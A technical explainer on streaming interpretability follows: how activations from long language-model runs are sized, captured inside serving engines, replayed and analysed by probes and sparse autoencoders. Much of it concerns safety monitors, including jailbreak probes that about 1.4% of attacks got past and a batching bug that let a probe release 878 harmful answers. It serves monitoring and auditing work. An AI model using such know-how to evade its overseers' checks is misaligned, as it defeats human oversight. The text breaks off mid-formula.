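# Streaming interpretability: analysing a model's activations over long runs without storing them all

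## What a long run is and why its activations are not all stored

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers study a language model through its activations. An activation is a vector of numbers that the model computes inside one layer for one small piece of text. A one-line question produces a few hundred of them. A long task produces far more than anyone can store, so researchers have to use streaming interpretability, which means reading each activation as it appears, using it to update a small summary and then discarding it.

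Here, a run is one continuous piece of work by a model, from the first input to the last output. It includes calls to outside tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and any moments at which the surrounding software clears or condenses the text in front of the model. Runs have become long. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages, for the model that Anthropic released in November 2026. Agents, meaning models that work through a task step by step with tools, fill such a window in ordinary work. The tasks in *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026), which are based on everyday AI use, take on average 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of execution.

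### What there is to record

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "She sat on the river bank" comes to about six. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical model with seven billion parameters. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, in the simplified form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use, one layer computes

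after attention = input + attention(input)

output = after attention + MLP(after attention)

The residual stream is this running sum, with one vector per token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. At any depth, a token's vector equals its starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. That makes the residual stream convenient to study, and most analyses in this field use it.

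Attention lets a model use context to distinguish the meanings of a word such as "bank", which starts with the same vector whether it means a riverside or a financial institution. At "bank", an attention layer gives a weight to each token up to that point. If "river" receives a large weight, the layer adds information from "river" to the residual stream at "bank", so later layers can use the riverside meaning.

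Attention uses two vectors for each past token, a key and a value. The model compares the key with the current token to set the past token's weight, and the value carries the information to pass on. The model computes both once and keeps them in the KV cache, which grows with every token. It first processes the prompt, many tokens at once, in a phase called prefill. It then generates new text one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Summarising a 300-page report is nearly all prefill. An agent writing code for an hour spends most of that hour in decode, with a burst of prefill whenever a tool returns text.

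An analyst reads an activation by attaching a hook, a piece of code that reads or copies the tensor (the array of numbers) passing through one point in the model. A hook on the fifteenth layer of a seven-billion-parameter model typically yields a vector of 4,096 numbers per token. Analysts often interpret these vectors with a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property. Given a thousand vectors from harmful requests and a thousand from harmless ones, training finds a direction that separates the two groups, and a new vector's position along that direction is its score. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For the token "bank", it might give a feature for rivers a strength of 6, one for sitting a strength of 2, and tens of thousands of others a strength of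 zero.

### Who needs to analyse long runs

Researchers who study reasoning need long runs because reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for tracing a computation through a model explain how it produced one specific token, and that it remains hard to summarise behaviour that spans many tokens. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Stream* that many recent studies leave contexts of more than 100 tokens to future work. Results from short texts may not carry over to longer ones. When Rosser and colleagues looked for the attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) that concentrate on a few influential steps of a reasoning trace, they found the heads harder to identify in longer traces, and they found different heads at different lengths.

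Auditors examine a run after it has finished, and the transcript is often too long for anyone to read closely. They want to know which parts to examine and whether the text leaves anything out. Activations might help with both, since a model can behave badly without writing that it is doing so. How much they add to the text is disputed. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which predictors with access to activations had no consistent advantage over those that had only the text.

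Operators of live services have the tightest constraint, because they want results while the model is still writing. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a system for running probes on live traffic, text filters can check streamed output only in chunks, whereas a probe can act at each token. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, cite evidence that probes can pick out high-stakes conversations using far less compute than a second language model that reads along. They give early stopping of malicious requests as a use for continuous access to activations.

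### The usual workflow and where it breaks

Most interpretability work follows a routine that the Kempner Institute's *Extract activations for interpretability* sets out for users of its software. The analyst loads a trained model on one GPU, attaches hooks to a few layers, runs a set of texts through the model, saves the activations to a file, and then fits probes or trains an SAE. The file is a full trace if it holds every activation of interest for every token. With a full trace, the analyst can later fit a second probe, try another layer from the file, or look at what surrounds an odd token.

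The routine works only if there is room to store the activations. The Kempner Institute puts the output of a single layer for 16 texts of 4,096 tokens at about a gigabyte, and advises starting with at most three to five layers. At the same precision, storing the outputs of all 32 layers for a million tokens would take over 500 gigabytes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a training set of activations from contexts of up to a million tokens would not fit in accelerator memory even on large clusters, and that training on such contexts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

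It also presupposes that the run has an end and that the analyst knows where it is. This holds for a million-token prompt, whose tokens can be counted in advance, but it may not hold for an agent's run. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent Codex keeps working until someone explicitly puts it "to sleep". Ordinary steps of analysis depend on the run's end. An analyst must know the run's length to keep a thousand evenly spaced tokens, and must have seen the whole run to subtract its average activation from each vector. The choice of input to a probe can also depend on the end, because one standard option described in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) is the vector at a designated position such as the last token, which an unfinished run does not yet have.

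Activations saved to disk can be read again, but a live model overwrites its working memory as it runs. The Kempner Institute's tool does this on a small scale. It holds only the latest activation for each layer and replaces it on every new forward pass (one trip through all the layers), which in decode usually processes one token per conversation. If an analyst at token 800,000 begins to suspect that something happened at token 12,000, the activation from that point will already have been overwritten. The analyst can still regenerate it by replay, which means feeding the saved tokens through the model again. The tokens take only a few bytes each to store, but replay requires computing time and access to the same model, and it comes too late for an operator who wanted to stop the run.

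### One-pass analysis

A one-pass analysis is designed to work within these limits. It processes each activation once, in order, and cannot return to it. It must keep any information it will need later in its running state, a fixed-size memory that it carries from token to token.

The simplest case is a running mean. The running state is the mean so far and a count, *n*, of the values seen, including the new one. When a new value *x* arrives, the update is

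new mean = old mean + (*x* − old mean) / *n*

For the values 2, 4 and 9, the running mean starts at 2. The second value changes it to 2 + (4 − 2)/2 = 3, and the third changes it to 3 + (9 − 3)/3 = 5, the same result as adding all three and dividing by 3. For activations, the same update applies to each of the 4,096 numbers separately. This requires storing only one vector and one counter, whether the run has a hundred tokens or a hundred million. The mean is correct for the run so far at every point, so there is no need to know in advance when the run will end.

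Here the one-pass answer equals the full-trace answer, apart from rounding. However, the analyst cannot answer questions the running state was not built for. The values 5, 5 and 5 also have a mean of 5, so the analyst cannot tell a steady signal from a late jump using the state alone. The state also does not record the order of the values, which matters when there is drift. Drift is a change over the run in how activations are distributed or in what a direction among them means. If activations at the start of a run differ from those at the end, their overall mean may resemble neither.

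Designers of language models face the same trade-off inside the model. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the KV cache as preserving token-level detail but growing with the text. Recurrent models instead carry a fixed-size state, a compressed summary of everything so far, and the paper lists compression loss among the main risks of updating such a state.

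### Partial records and shortened inputs

Two quite different ways of reducing data are easy to confuse because both produce a smaller file.

To make a partial record, the analyst runs the model on the whole text but saves only some of the activations, such as every hundredth vector or those at which a probe fired, or a summary such as a running mean. To shorten the input, the analyst runs the model again on only part of the text, perhaps because the whole is too long for the available tools. This can change the activations themselves.

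In the river bank example, if the model reads the full sentence and the analyst saves only the vector at "bank", that vector still contains what attention brought over from "river". If the analyst instead deletes "river" and runs the model on "She sat on the bank", the vector at "bank" is different. It accurately reflects how the model processes the shortened sentence, but not what the model computed in the original run.

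Where the cut falls matters because these language models attend only backwards, from each token to itself and the tokens before it. Earlier text can therefore affect an activation, but later text cannot.

| What the analyst does | Activations at the tokens that remain |
|---|---|
| Runs the whole text, saves every hundredth vector | True |
| Runs the whole text, saves only a running mean | True when read, then gone |
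| Replays all the saved tokens in their original context | True, apart from small numerical differences |
| Runs only the first 10,000 tokens | True, apart from small numerical differences, but silent on the rest of the run |
| Runs only the last 10,000 tokens | Changed |
| Deletes a passage from the middle | True before the gap, changed after it |

Context resets complicate the table. When an agent's software drops old text during a run, the model continues from the shorter version, and the activations it then produces are the correct ones for that run. An analyst who later replays the full transcript gets the wrong activations, because the replay includes text that the model no longer had.

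An experiment by Oldfield and colleagues gives some indication of how wrong a conclusion from changed activations might be, though it did not shorten any transcripts. They trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had altered a model's answer. Some monitors used the model's original computations, and others used computations on an altered transcript: a paraphrase, the same words repackaged as a single message, or the same conversation with an extra system prompt at the start. They scored the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In their main comparison, across four models, monitors scored 0.96 to 0.98 on the original computations, 0.95 to 0.97 on the repackaged text, and 0.87 to 0.91 on paraphrases. Across all settings, the original's advantage over the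 best alternative was at most 0.014. Replaying the exact tokens gave nearly the same performance as using the live KV cache.

A changed context may therefore do little harm to a monitor that only has to be right on average. The result is less reassuring for shortened inputs, because none of the alterations was meant to remove information, whereas a cut can remove the sentence that drove the behaviour. The original computations were also notably more useful on examples where paraphrasing changed what the model did, which are the cases where an auditor would least want errors. In addition, each monitor was trained and tested on the same kind of altered transcript. A probe trained on whole runs and then applied to excerpts could do considerably worse, because it has not been trained on excerpts.

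## Estimating the data volume and choosing between storing and recomputing

An analyst can estimate the size of a full trace before running the model. For the residual stream, the calculation needs four numbers:

bytes = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

*Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model card for Moonshot AI's open-weight reasoning model of the same name, lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168. The width is the length of the vector for each token at each layer. At two bytes per 16-bit number, one vector takes 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes, or about 14 KB. The vectors from all 61 layers take 0.87 MB per token, or 0.87 TB per million tokens.

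In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports saving the activations of a single layer of this model for 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 TB on disk after compression. The formula predicts 43 TB of raw data, so the reported size is 23% smaller. That fits 16-bit storage. In 8-bit numbers, the raw data would have come to 21.5 TB, less than the reported size, and in 32-bit numbers, compression would have had to remove more than 60%. Saving all 61 layers would have produced 2.6 petabytes (PB, or thousands of terabytes) of raw data.

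### What changes the estimate

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the data volume. Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer replaces one large MLP with 384 small parallel networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. The experts add parameters without widening the residual stream. The successor has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the model card *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers at the same width, so the volume grows only to 1.33 TB per million tokens.

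The listed width can also understate the data volume. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model, V4-Pro, with the same 61 layers and width of 7,168, but its residual stream consists of four parallel vectors per token, which the model mixes to form each layer's input. Storing the whole stream takes 3.5 TB per million tokens. An analyst could save only the mixed input in a quarter of the space, but could not recover the four original vectors from it.

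Finally, an analyst may want more than one vector per layer. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at three places in every layer of five Gemma 3 models: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. If the three vectors have equal width, storing all three triples the volume. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 PB of data to produce these tools.

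### Attention patterns

Attention weights take up far more space in a long context, because each token has a weight for every token before it. The pattern of one attention head is a table with a row and a column for each token, so the formula becomes

bytes = tokens² × heads × layers × bytes per number

At 100,000 tokens, one attention pattern stored at 16 bits per entry takes 20 GB. Rosser and colleagues use the same figure to estimate the storage for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers and 8 heads per layer. They report a total of 3.84 TB, which would be right for 24 layers, but 34 × 8 × 20 GB is 5.44 TB. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so nearly half of each pattern is empty, and omitting that half would reduce the 5.44 TB to about 2.7 TB.

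Kimi K2 Thinking has 64 heads per layer and a residual stream 7,168 wide, so its attention patterns take more space than the residual stream after 112 tokens (7,168 / 64). At 100,000 tokens, the patterns would take 78 TB and the residual stream 87 GB.

Most serving software never holds the full attention pattern in memory. FlashAttention, a standard method, computes exact attention block by block, so a hook has no finished pattern to copy. The analyst can save the keys and the queries (the vectors that tokens compare with the keys) and recompute any part of the pattern later. The storage needed for both grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The analyst can instead keep only the strongest links, as Rosser and colleagues' Stream algorithm does.

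Newer architectures have fewer attention patterns to record. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep full attention, and the other 69 carry a fixed-size state. But 24 layers with 96 heads each would still produce 4.6 PB of patterns at a million tokens.

### From volumes to data rates

Whether a system can save activations while the model runs depends on their volume per second. The table uses the dimensions of Kimi K2 Thinking. The two decode speeds are illustrative, and Goodfire measured the prefill speed on a server with eight GPUs.

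| Work | Tokens per second | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent in decode | 50 | 0.7 MB/s | 44 MB/s |
| 200 agents in decode on one server | 10,000 | 143 MB/s | 8.7 GB/s |
| Prefill on one server | 14,000 | 201 MB/s | 12.2 GB/s |

Saving activations to disk is limited by the GPU's link to its host computer and by the drive's write speed. A current data-centre GPU usually connects to its host by a PCIe 5.0 link, which carries at most about 64 GB a second in each direction. A fast solid-state drive writes roughly 3 to 10 GB a second, and a hard disk about 0.25. The link and either type of drive can keep up with the activations from one layer. Saving the activations from all layers during prefill would take up a fifth of one GPU's link and need several drives working together.

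A single agent in decode never comes near these limits. The problem is that its data accumulates. At 44 MB a second, it produces 3.8 TB a day.

Activation data can also arrive in bursts well above the average rate. If a tool returns 8,000 tokens of text, prefill can produce 7 GB of all-layer activations almost at once. Transferring them over the link would take over a tenth of a second, and writing them to a typical drive would take more than a second. Meanwhile, they occupy GPU memory that the KV cache also needs. Goodfire warns that making the model wait for such transfers is the quickest way to ruin its speed, so it copies activations out in the background.

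### Ways to keep less

The next table shows what each way of saving space would achieve for a million tokens from the same model.

| What the analyst keeps | Size | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, 16-bit | 874 GB | Storage |
| All layers, compressed as well as Goodfire's data | about 670 GB | Processor time |
| All layers, 8-bit | 437 GB | Small differences between values |
| One layer, 16-bit | 14.3 GB | Every other layer |
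| A 32-bit running mean for each layer | 1.7 MB at any length | Individual tokens and their order |
| The tokens, for replay | 4 MB | Computing time later, and perhaps exact agreement |

Compression saves little space because many of the digits in an activation are close to random. Lower precision saves more, but each layer needs its own scale. McDougall and colleagues note that the typical size of activations can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and between places within a layer. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so a single scale for the whole model would round most activations in some layers to zero.

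Keeping only one layer saves a lot of data, but some purposes need more. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Anthropic to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. About 1.4% of attacks got past a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. In Kimi K3, a single layer may also contain less information about later computation, because the model's layers can read the residual streams of earlier layers directly.

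### Why replay is fast

The saved tokens are over 200,000 times smaller than the activations they can regenerate. Saving the token IDs is safer than saving only the text, since retokenizing the text may produce different tokens.

Replay is also much faster than the original run. At Goodfire's prefill speed, replaying 250,000 tokens, which nearly fills Kimi K2 Thinking's context window, would take 18 seconds. Generating those tokens at 50 a second would have taken 83 minutes. The real gap would probably be somewhat smaller, because later tokens have more earlier tokens to attend to.

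In decode, the model cannot start on a token until it has chosen the previous one. At each step it loads its active weights from GPU memory and uses them on only one token per conversation. In a replay all the tokens are already known, so the model can process thousands together and use each weight it loads on many of them. If each weight took half a byte, decoding a single conversation would load 16 GB of weights per token, whereas replaying 8,000 tokens in one prefill pass would load at most the full 500 GB once, or 63 MB per token. Servers narrow this gap by decoding many conversations at once, but *LLM-42* (2026) points out that decode remains sequential within each one.

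Goodfire relied on this difference when it harvested activations, capturing them only in prefill from texts that a model had already written. The job took six hours on ten servers. At 100 tokens a second, which Goodfire gives as a naive rate, it would have taken 347 days.

An analyst who needs only a short stretch of a run can avoid replaying everything before it by saving the KV cache too. DeepSeek does something similar to avoid repeating prefill when several requests begin with the same text. V4-Pro keeps a compressed cache for the distant past and an uncompressed one for the latest 128 tokens. The uncompressed entries are about eight times larger in total than the compressed ones, so DeepSeek can save all of them, save them at intervals, or save none and recompute them. If it saves none, the model must reprocess 128 × 61 = 7,808 tokens to restore the current window. An analyst with the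 compressed cache could therefore examine token 800,000 by starting about 7,800 tokens earlier and discarding the activations from those earlier tokens.

### Why replay may give different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the software often chooses the split according to how many tokens it is processing, so an activation can depend on which other users' requests shared the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a primary reason the same prompt can produce different answers. Replay by prefill also changes the number of tokens per pass, so its results may differ even on an otherwise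 idle server.

Hardware also affects how much a model's outputs vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the most likely token varied when models answered the same questions on different numbers of GPUs and with different batch sizes. Going from two GPUs to four generally increased the variation, while larger batches reduced it. Calculating in 32-bit numbers removed most of the numerical error but takes twice the memory.

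These differences can have large effects on generated text. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs, even though the model always chose its most likely token. One changed token alters everything the model writes afterwards. During replay, rounding errors cannot change the text, because the saved tokens fix it. This may be why Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors performed almost equally well on replayed and live computations.

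In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can also swap one expert for another if the router gives them nearly equal scores for the last of the eight places. The activation may then change by much more than a rounding error, because the token passes through a different expert. The analyst can prevent this by recording the chosen experts and forcing the same choices in the replay. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the record takes less than 1 GB per million tokens. DeepSeek already computes expert choices separately and saves them, although it does so to stabilise training. In V4-Pro's first three layers, the token's identity alone determines the experts, so rounding cannot affect the choice.

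The largest errors are likely to come from replaying the wrong context, such as the full transcript of a run with context resets. Errors can also arise if the serving system evicted entries from the KV cache to save memory and the replay keeps them. The log therefore has to record exactly which tokens and cache entries were available for each call to the model. Compression built into the model, as in V4-Pro, is less of a problem because the replay repeats it.

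### Making replay exact

Several groups have built software that gives a token the same result whatever else is in the batch. *CoRun* (2026) credits Thinking Machines, SGLang and vLLM (the last two are widely used serving programs) with fixing the order of additions, and a method called TBIK with extending this to different numbers of GPUs. Such software is usually slower. LLM-42 reduces the slowdown by sending only some tokens through the slower calculations. CoRun instead fixes the number of tokens that the GPU processes at a time. This limits how freely a server can combine requests, but it suits services where every request has to be reproducible.

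DeepSeek reports a smaller penalty for V4, describing the overhead as negligible. V4 uses one attention program that handles a sequence on a single processing unit and another that spreads it over several, and both add numbers in the same order. DeepSeek says the results match bit for bit between training and live use. This is encouraging for replay, which, like training, processes whole texts at once.

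All of these methods have to be in place during the original run. If an ordinary server produced the original activations, a deterministic replay will produce the same activations every time, but they may differ from the originals. Saving every thousandth token's activations at all layers during the run takes 0.87 GB per million tokens and lets the analyst measure the mismatch directly.

### Store or regenerate

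*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, recommends saving activations to disk when training probes that read a single layer. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, instead recommend regenerating activations during training. They found that moving activations out of GPU memory took far longer than recomputing them, and that they could test several probes at once on each fresh batch.

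The Google DeepMind researchers attribute the disagreement to the number of layers, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. If a server can regenerate activations at Goodfire's 14,000 tokens a second and a drive can read 5 GB a second, the drive delivers about 350,000 tokens a second for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, 25 times the regeneration rate. For all 61 layers, it delivers only 5,700, so regeneration is more than twice as fast. With several drives in parallel, storage could be faster again, whereas slow network storage would increase regeneration's advantage.

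Storing activations is also more worthwhile when they will be reused. The researchers trained the Gemini probes for 1,000 passes over the same data. Because they had saved the activations, they could train on a small machine without keeping a production model loaded. Storage can make sense for many layers too. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes and levels of sparsity at each place in each layer, so they could use the same activations repeatedly. A probe that scores live traffic needs each activation only once, so there is no reason to store it.

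Auditing a single long run usually falls between these cases, and the auditor can combine the two approaches. For a million tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, saving the tokens, the expert choices, one layer's activations at every token and all layers' activations at every thousandth token takes about 16 GB, compared with 874 GB for the full trace. The auditor can search the saved layer immediately and replay only the passages that need a closer look.

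## Capturing activations from a model while it serves requests

To save activations from even one layer during a live run, an analyst needs code inside the program that serves the model. Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang run one copy of a model for many users at once and reorganise its computation to run faster. An ordinary hook, written to handle one text at a time, may slow the service badly, collect nothing, or collect data from another user's request.

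### Why an ordinary hook fails

A serving engine uses continuous batching, choosing before each forward pass which requests to advance, so requests can start and finish at different times. It stacks their tokens in one tensor with a row for each token. One pass might contain a single new token from each of 30 conversations and 500 tokens of a new request's prompt. When a request ends, tokens from other requests take its rows. The hook receives the tensor without labels showing which request each row belongs to.

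The engine splits long prompts into chunks, a technique called chunked prefill, so that they don't delay other requests. With 2,000-token chunks, a 100,000-token document reaches the hook in 50 pieces, each batched with other users' tokens.

With prefix caching, a hook can miss part of a request. If a request begins with text whose keys and values are still in the KV cache, the engine reuses them instead of processing those tokens again. An agent usually sends its whole conversation with every call to the model, so most of a request may come from the cache. The hook captures a token's activations only when the model first processes it, which may have been in an earlier request or, for a shared system prompt, in another user's request. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes LMSM, a system that turns probes into live safety checks. LMSM reads a prompt's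 activations only at the last token, which vLLM always computes.

Large models also need several GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer between them, and the GPUs then combine their results. If the analyst attaches a hook on all eight GPUs of a server, the hooks collect incomplete pieces of the layer's output before the results are combined, and eight copies of the same complete vector afterwards.

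CUDA graphs can stop the hook from running. A forward pass consists of many small GPU programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one by one. In decode, each kernel does so little work that launching it takes a noticeable share of the time. A CUDA graph records the sequence of kernels so that the CPU can launch them all with a single command. According to *DeltaServe* (2026), engines can often record a whole decode pass. In prefill, where prompt lengths vary, they record the stable parts and run attention normally. Replaying the recording repeats the GPU's work but skips the Python code around it, including any ordinary hook.

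An analyst can turn the recordings off with a vLLM setting, but the service then runs much more slowly. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same probe-based check on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the server kept 35–49% of its normal throughput with a Python hook and at least 96% with the capture built into the CUDA graph.

### Matching rows to requests

To label the rows, the analyst needs the engine's own schedule. *Undercurrent* gives an algorithm that uses three numbers for each request: the length of its prompt, how many of its tokens the model has already processed, and how many are in this pass. The requests fill the tensor in a known order, so for the *i*-th token of a request in this pass, counting from 0,

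row = rows used by the requests before it + *i*

position = tokens already processed + *i*

If the position is at least the prompt length, the model generated that token. The table follows three requests through two passes.

| Pass | Request | Prompt length | Already processed | In this pass | Rows | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | B | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1–4 | 4–7 |
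| 1 | C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5–7 | 0–2 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0–1 | 8–9 |
| 2 | C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the first pass, A is writing its answer. Its token is at position 7 and its prompt has five tokens, so the token's index among the generated tokens is 7 − 5 = 2. Counting starts at 0, so this is the third generated token. B is halfway through its prompt, and C has just arrived. Row 3 is the third of B's rows, so *i* = 2 and its position is 4 + 2 = 6. A then finishes, so row 0 belongs to B in the second pass. C's only row in that pass holds the first token the model generated for C.

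A one-pass analysis that kept its running state by row would now add B's activations to A's running mean. Zhang and colleagues tested this mistake on a probe that updates its score at every token. When they stored the scores by row and stopped clearing them for new requests, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed. The server released answers to 878 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, that the correct version had refused. Ordinary batching was enough to cause these errors, without any attack on the system.

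These positions count tokens within one request, but an agent typically sends a new request after each tool call. For a long run, the analyst therefore also has to record which requests make up the run and where the new text begins in each. An engine that runs short of memory may evict a request and process its tokens again later. The analysis would then count those tokens twice, unless its running state also stores the highest position processed so far and it skips tokens up to that point. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, so some activations belong to rejected tokens that never entered the text. LMSM does not support speculative decoding and will not start if it is on.

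### Moving activations off the GPU

Once the rows have labels, the capture system still has to move the activations off the GPU without stalling the model. DMI-Lib, a capture library by Yu and colleagues, does this in six steps.

1. **Copy on the GPU.** When the forward pass reaches a capture point, a kernel copies the tensor into a ring buffer in GPU memory. A ring buffer is a fixed block of memory that the writer fills from start to end and then begins again, reusing space that the reader has finished with. The model carries on with the original tensor.
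2. **Queue a descriptor.** The same kernel writes a 64-byte note in a second ring, giving the tensor's location and length and marking it as ready. This ring sits in memory that the CPU can check cheaply.
3. **Drain to pinned memory.** A CPU thread watches the second ring. When enough tensors are ready, it starts a batch of transfers to pinned memory, which is host memory that the operating system may not move, so the transfer can run in the background.
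4. **Free the pinned memory.** Pinned memory is limited, so another thread moves the data to ordinary memory and releases the space.
5. **Rejoin the metadata.** The engine knew before the pass which capture points it would reach and which tokens it would process. DMI-Lib put this information in a queue on the CPU at that time. It now matches the first tensor with the first entry, restores the tensor's shape and cuts it into one piece per request.
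6. **Write.** The pieces go to a database with their labels.

The copy in the first step is a GPU operation, so the engine can record it in the CUDA graph with everything else. The labels never have to pass through the GPU. But the matching relies on strict order, so if one tensor went missing unnoticed, every later tensor would get the label of the one before it.

Goodfire modified SGLang to do the same job more simply. Its version also copies each tensor to a reserved area of GPU memory first, then queues a record on the CPU with a pointer to the copy, the metadata, and a marker that shows when the GPU has finished copying. One thread waits for the marker and moves the tensor to pinned memory. A second thread splits the batch into separate texts, adds each chunk's offset to recover the true positions, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

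Here the descriptor includes the labels, so nothing has to be matched up later. The drawback is that CPU code has to run at every capture, and Goodfire left out support for CUDA graphs. This was acceptable in a prefill-only job, where launch times matter less. An operator monitoring agents during decode would need something closer to DMI-Lib.

vLLM has a simpler option for replay. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms explains that the engine can pass hidden states from selected layers to a dummy model, which stores them in KV-cache pages for export. The method saves them only for prompt tokens, which is enough for replay because the whole saved run is the prompt. Its drawback is memory use. Schmitt-Ulms puts four layers of Qwen3-8B at 268 MB for 8,000 tokens, so 250,000 tokens would need over 8 GB. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, users must also turn off chunked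 prefill, so the engine has to process even a very long prompt in one pass.

### Keeping the analysis on the GPU

A one-pass analysis often doesn't need to move activations off the GPU. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) compiles the analysis into the CUDA graph and sends only the result to the CPU. At a width of 4,096, a 16-bit activation takes 8 KB and a probe score takes 4 bytes, about 2,000 times less. LMSM works similarly and also keeps each request's running state on the GPU. One of its checks uses a transcoder (a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input) with 163,840 features, but computes only the 15 it needs.

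The saving depends on the analysis. Some SAEs keep only the strongest few features for each token, so the GPU must compute all the features to find them. In tests by Blum and colleagues, running complete SAEs on one layer lengthened the time between tokens by 2.6–9.1%, and running them on five layers lengthened it by 13.5–42.8%. The SAEs also left less memory for the KV cache, so the server could handle fewer requests at once. Answering a question the analyst did not plan for still requires a replay.

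### What capture costs

The published overheads range from under 1% to over 700%, mostly because the tests differ in how much they capture.

| Tool | What it captured or computed | Test | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 7 points per layer, 224–280 in all | 500 requests offline, models of 4–14 billion parameters, one H100 GPU | 0.4–6.8% |
| PyTorch hooks | The same | The same | 34–60% |
| DMI-Lib | The output of every layer | Live serving in vLLM at moderate load | About 6% |
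| DMI-Lib | 325 points, including attention patterns | Prefill only | 575–726% |
| PyTorch hooks | The same | The same | 807% |
| vLLM-Lens | One layer, every token | 1,000 answers from the 30-billion-parameter OPT | About 20% |
| OrigaMI | Nine analysis and steering methods, one at a time | Four models of 8–123 billion parameters, A100 GPUs | 1.84% on average |
| LMSM | Probe scores or 15 features | Two models of 4 billion parameters, one H100 GPU | Up to 3.6% |

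PyTorch, the standard library for writing these models, uses ordinary Python hooks. vLLM-Lens is an open-source plugin for running probes and steering in vLLM. The overheads above 100% measure added time, so 726% means that the job took over eight times as long, whereas OrigaMI and LMSM report lost throughput. The two measures are nearly equal for small values, but a server that loses 65% of its throughput takes almost three times as long to do the same work.

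Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B to separate the two main causes of slowdown, slower computation and waiting for data to be copied. The full DMI-Lib added 1.4% to the time for a prefill pass and 5.1% to a decode step. When they removed the GPU ring buffer, the library fell back on Python callbacks and the overheads rose to 22% and 64%. At least 94% of that extra time was slower computation, which they attributed to losing CUDA graphs and the rest of the optimised path. The extraction built into Hugging Face Transformers, a common library for running models, barely slowed the computation but made the model wait for each transfer. This added 106% in prefill, where there is most to copy, and 11% in decode.

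Each team benchmarked its own tool, and the comparisons with rivals go out of date quickly. Yu and colleagues tested an early version of vLLM Hook, a plugin from IBM, and found it unusable even at one request per second, because users waited 10–15 times as long as normal for the first token. The newer version that Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *vLLM Hook v1* keeps CUDA graphs on by default. The developers of vLLM-Lens found it 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of NNsight, a popular research library, but found no difference in speed on one GPU when they tested it against a development version of NNsight.

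The tests are also short. In DMI-Lib's live-serving test, requests arrived for only 30 seconds at each rate, and the database was in memory, which an hour-long run would fill. In a separate test, writing to a database on disk added 4.9% to the total time, compared with 1.3% for one in memory. The prompts and answers averaged only a few hundred tokens each. Longer contexts could raise or lower the overhead. They make each decode step take longer, so copying one token's activations becomes a smaller part of it, but long tool results create larger bursts of activations to copy during prefill.

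### When data arrive faster than they drain

A buffer can absorb a burst, but it cannot make up for a drain that is too slow on average. It fills after

time = buffer size / (rate in − rate out)

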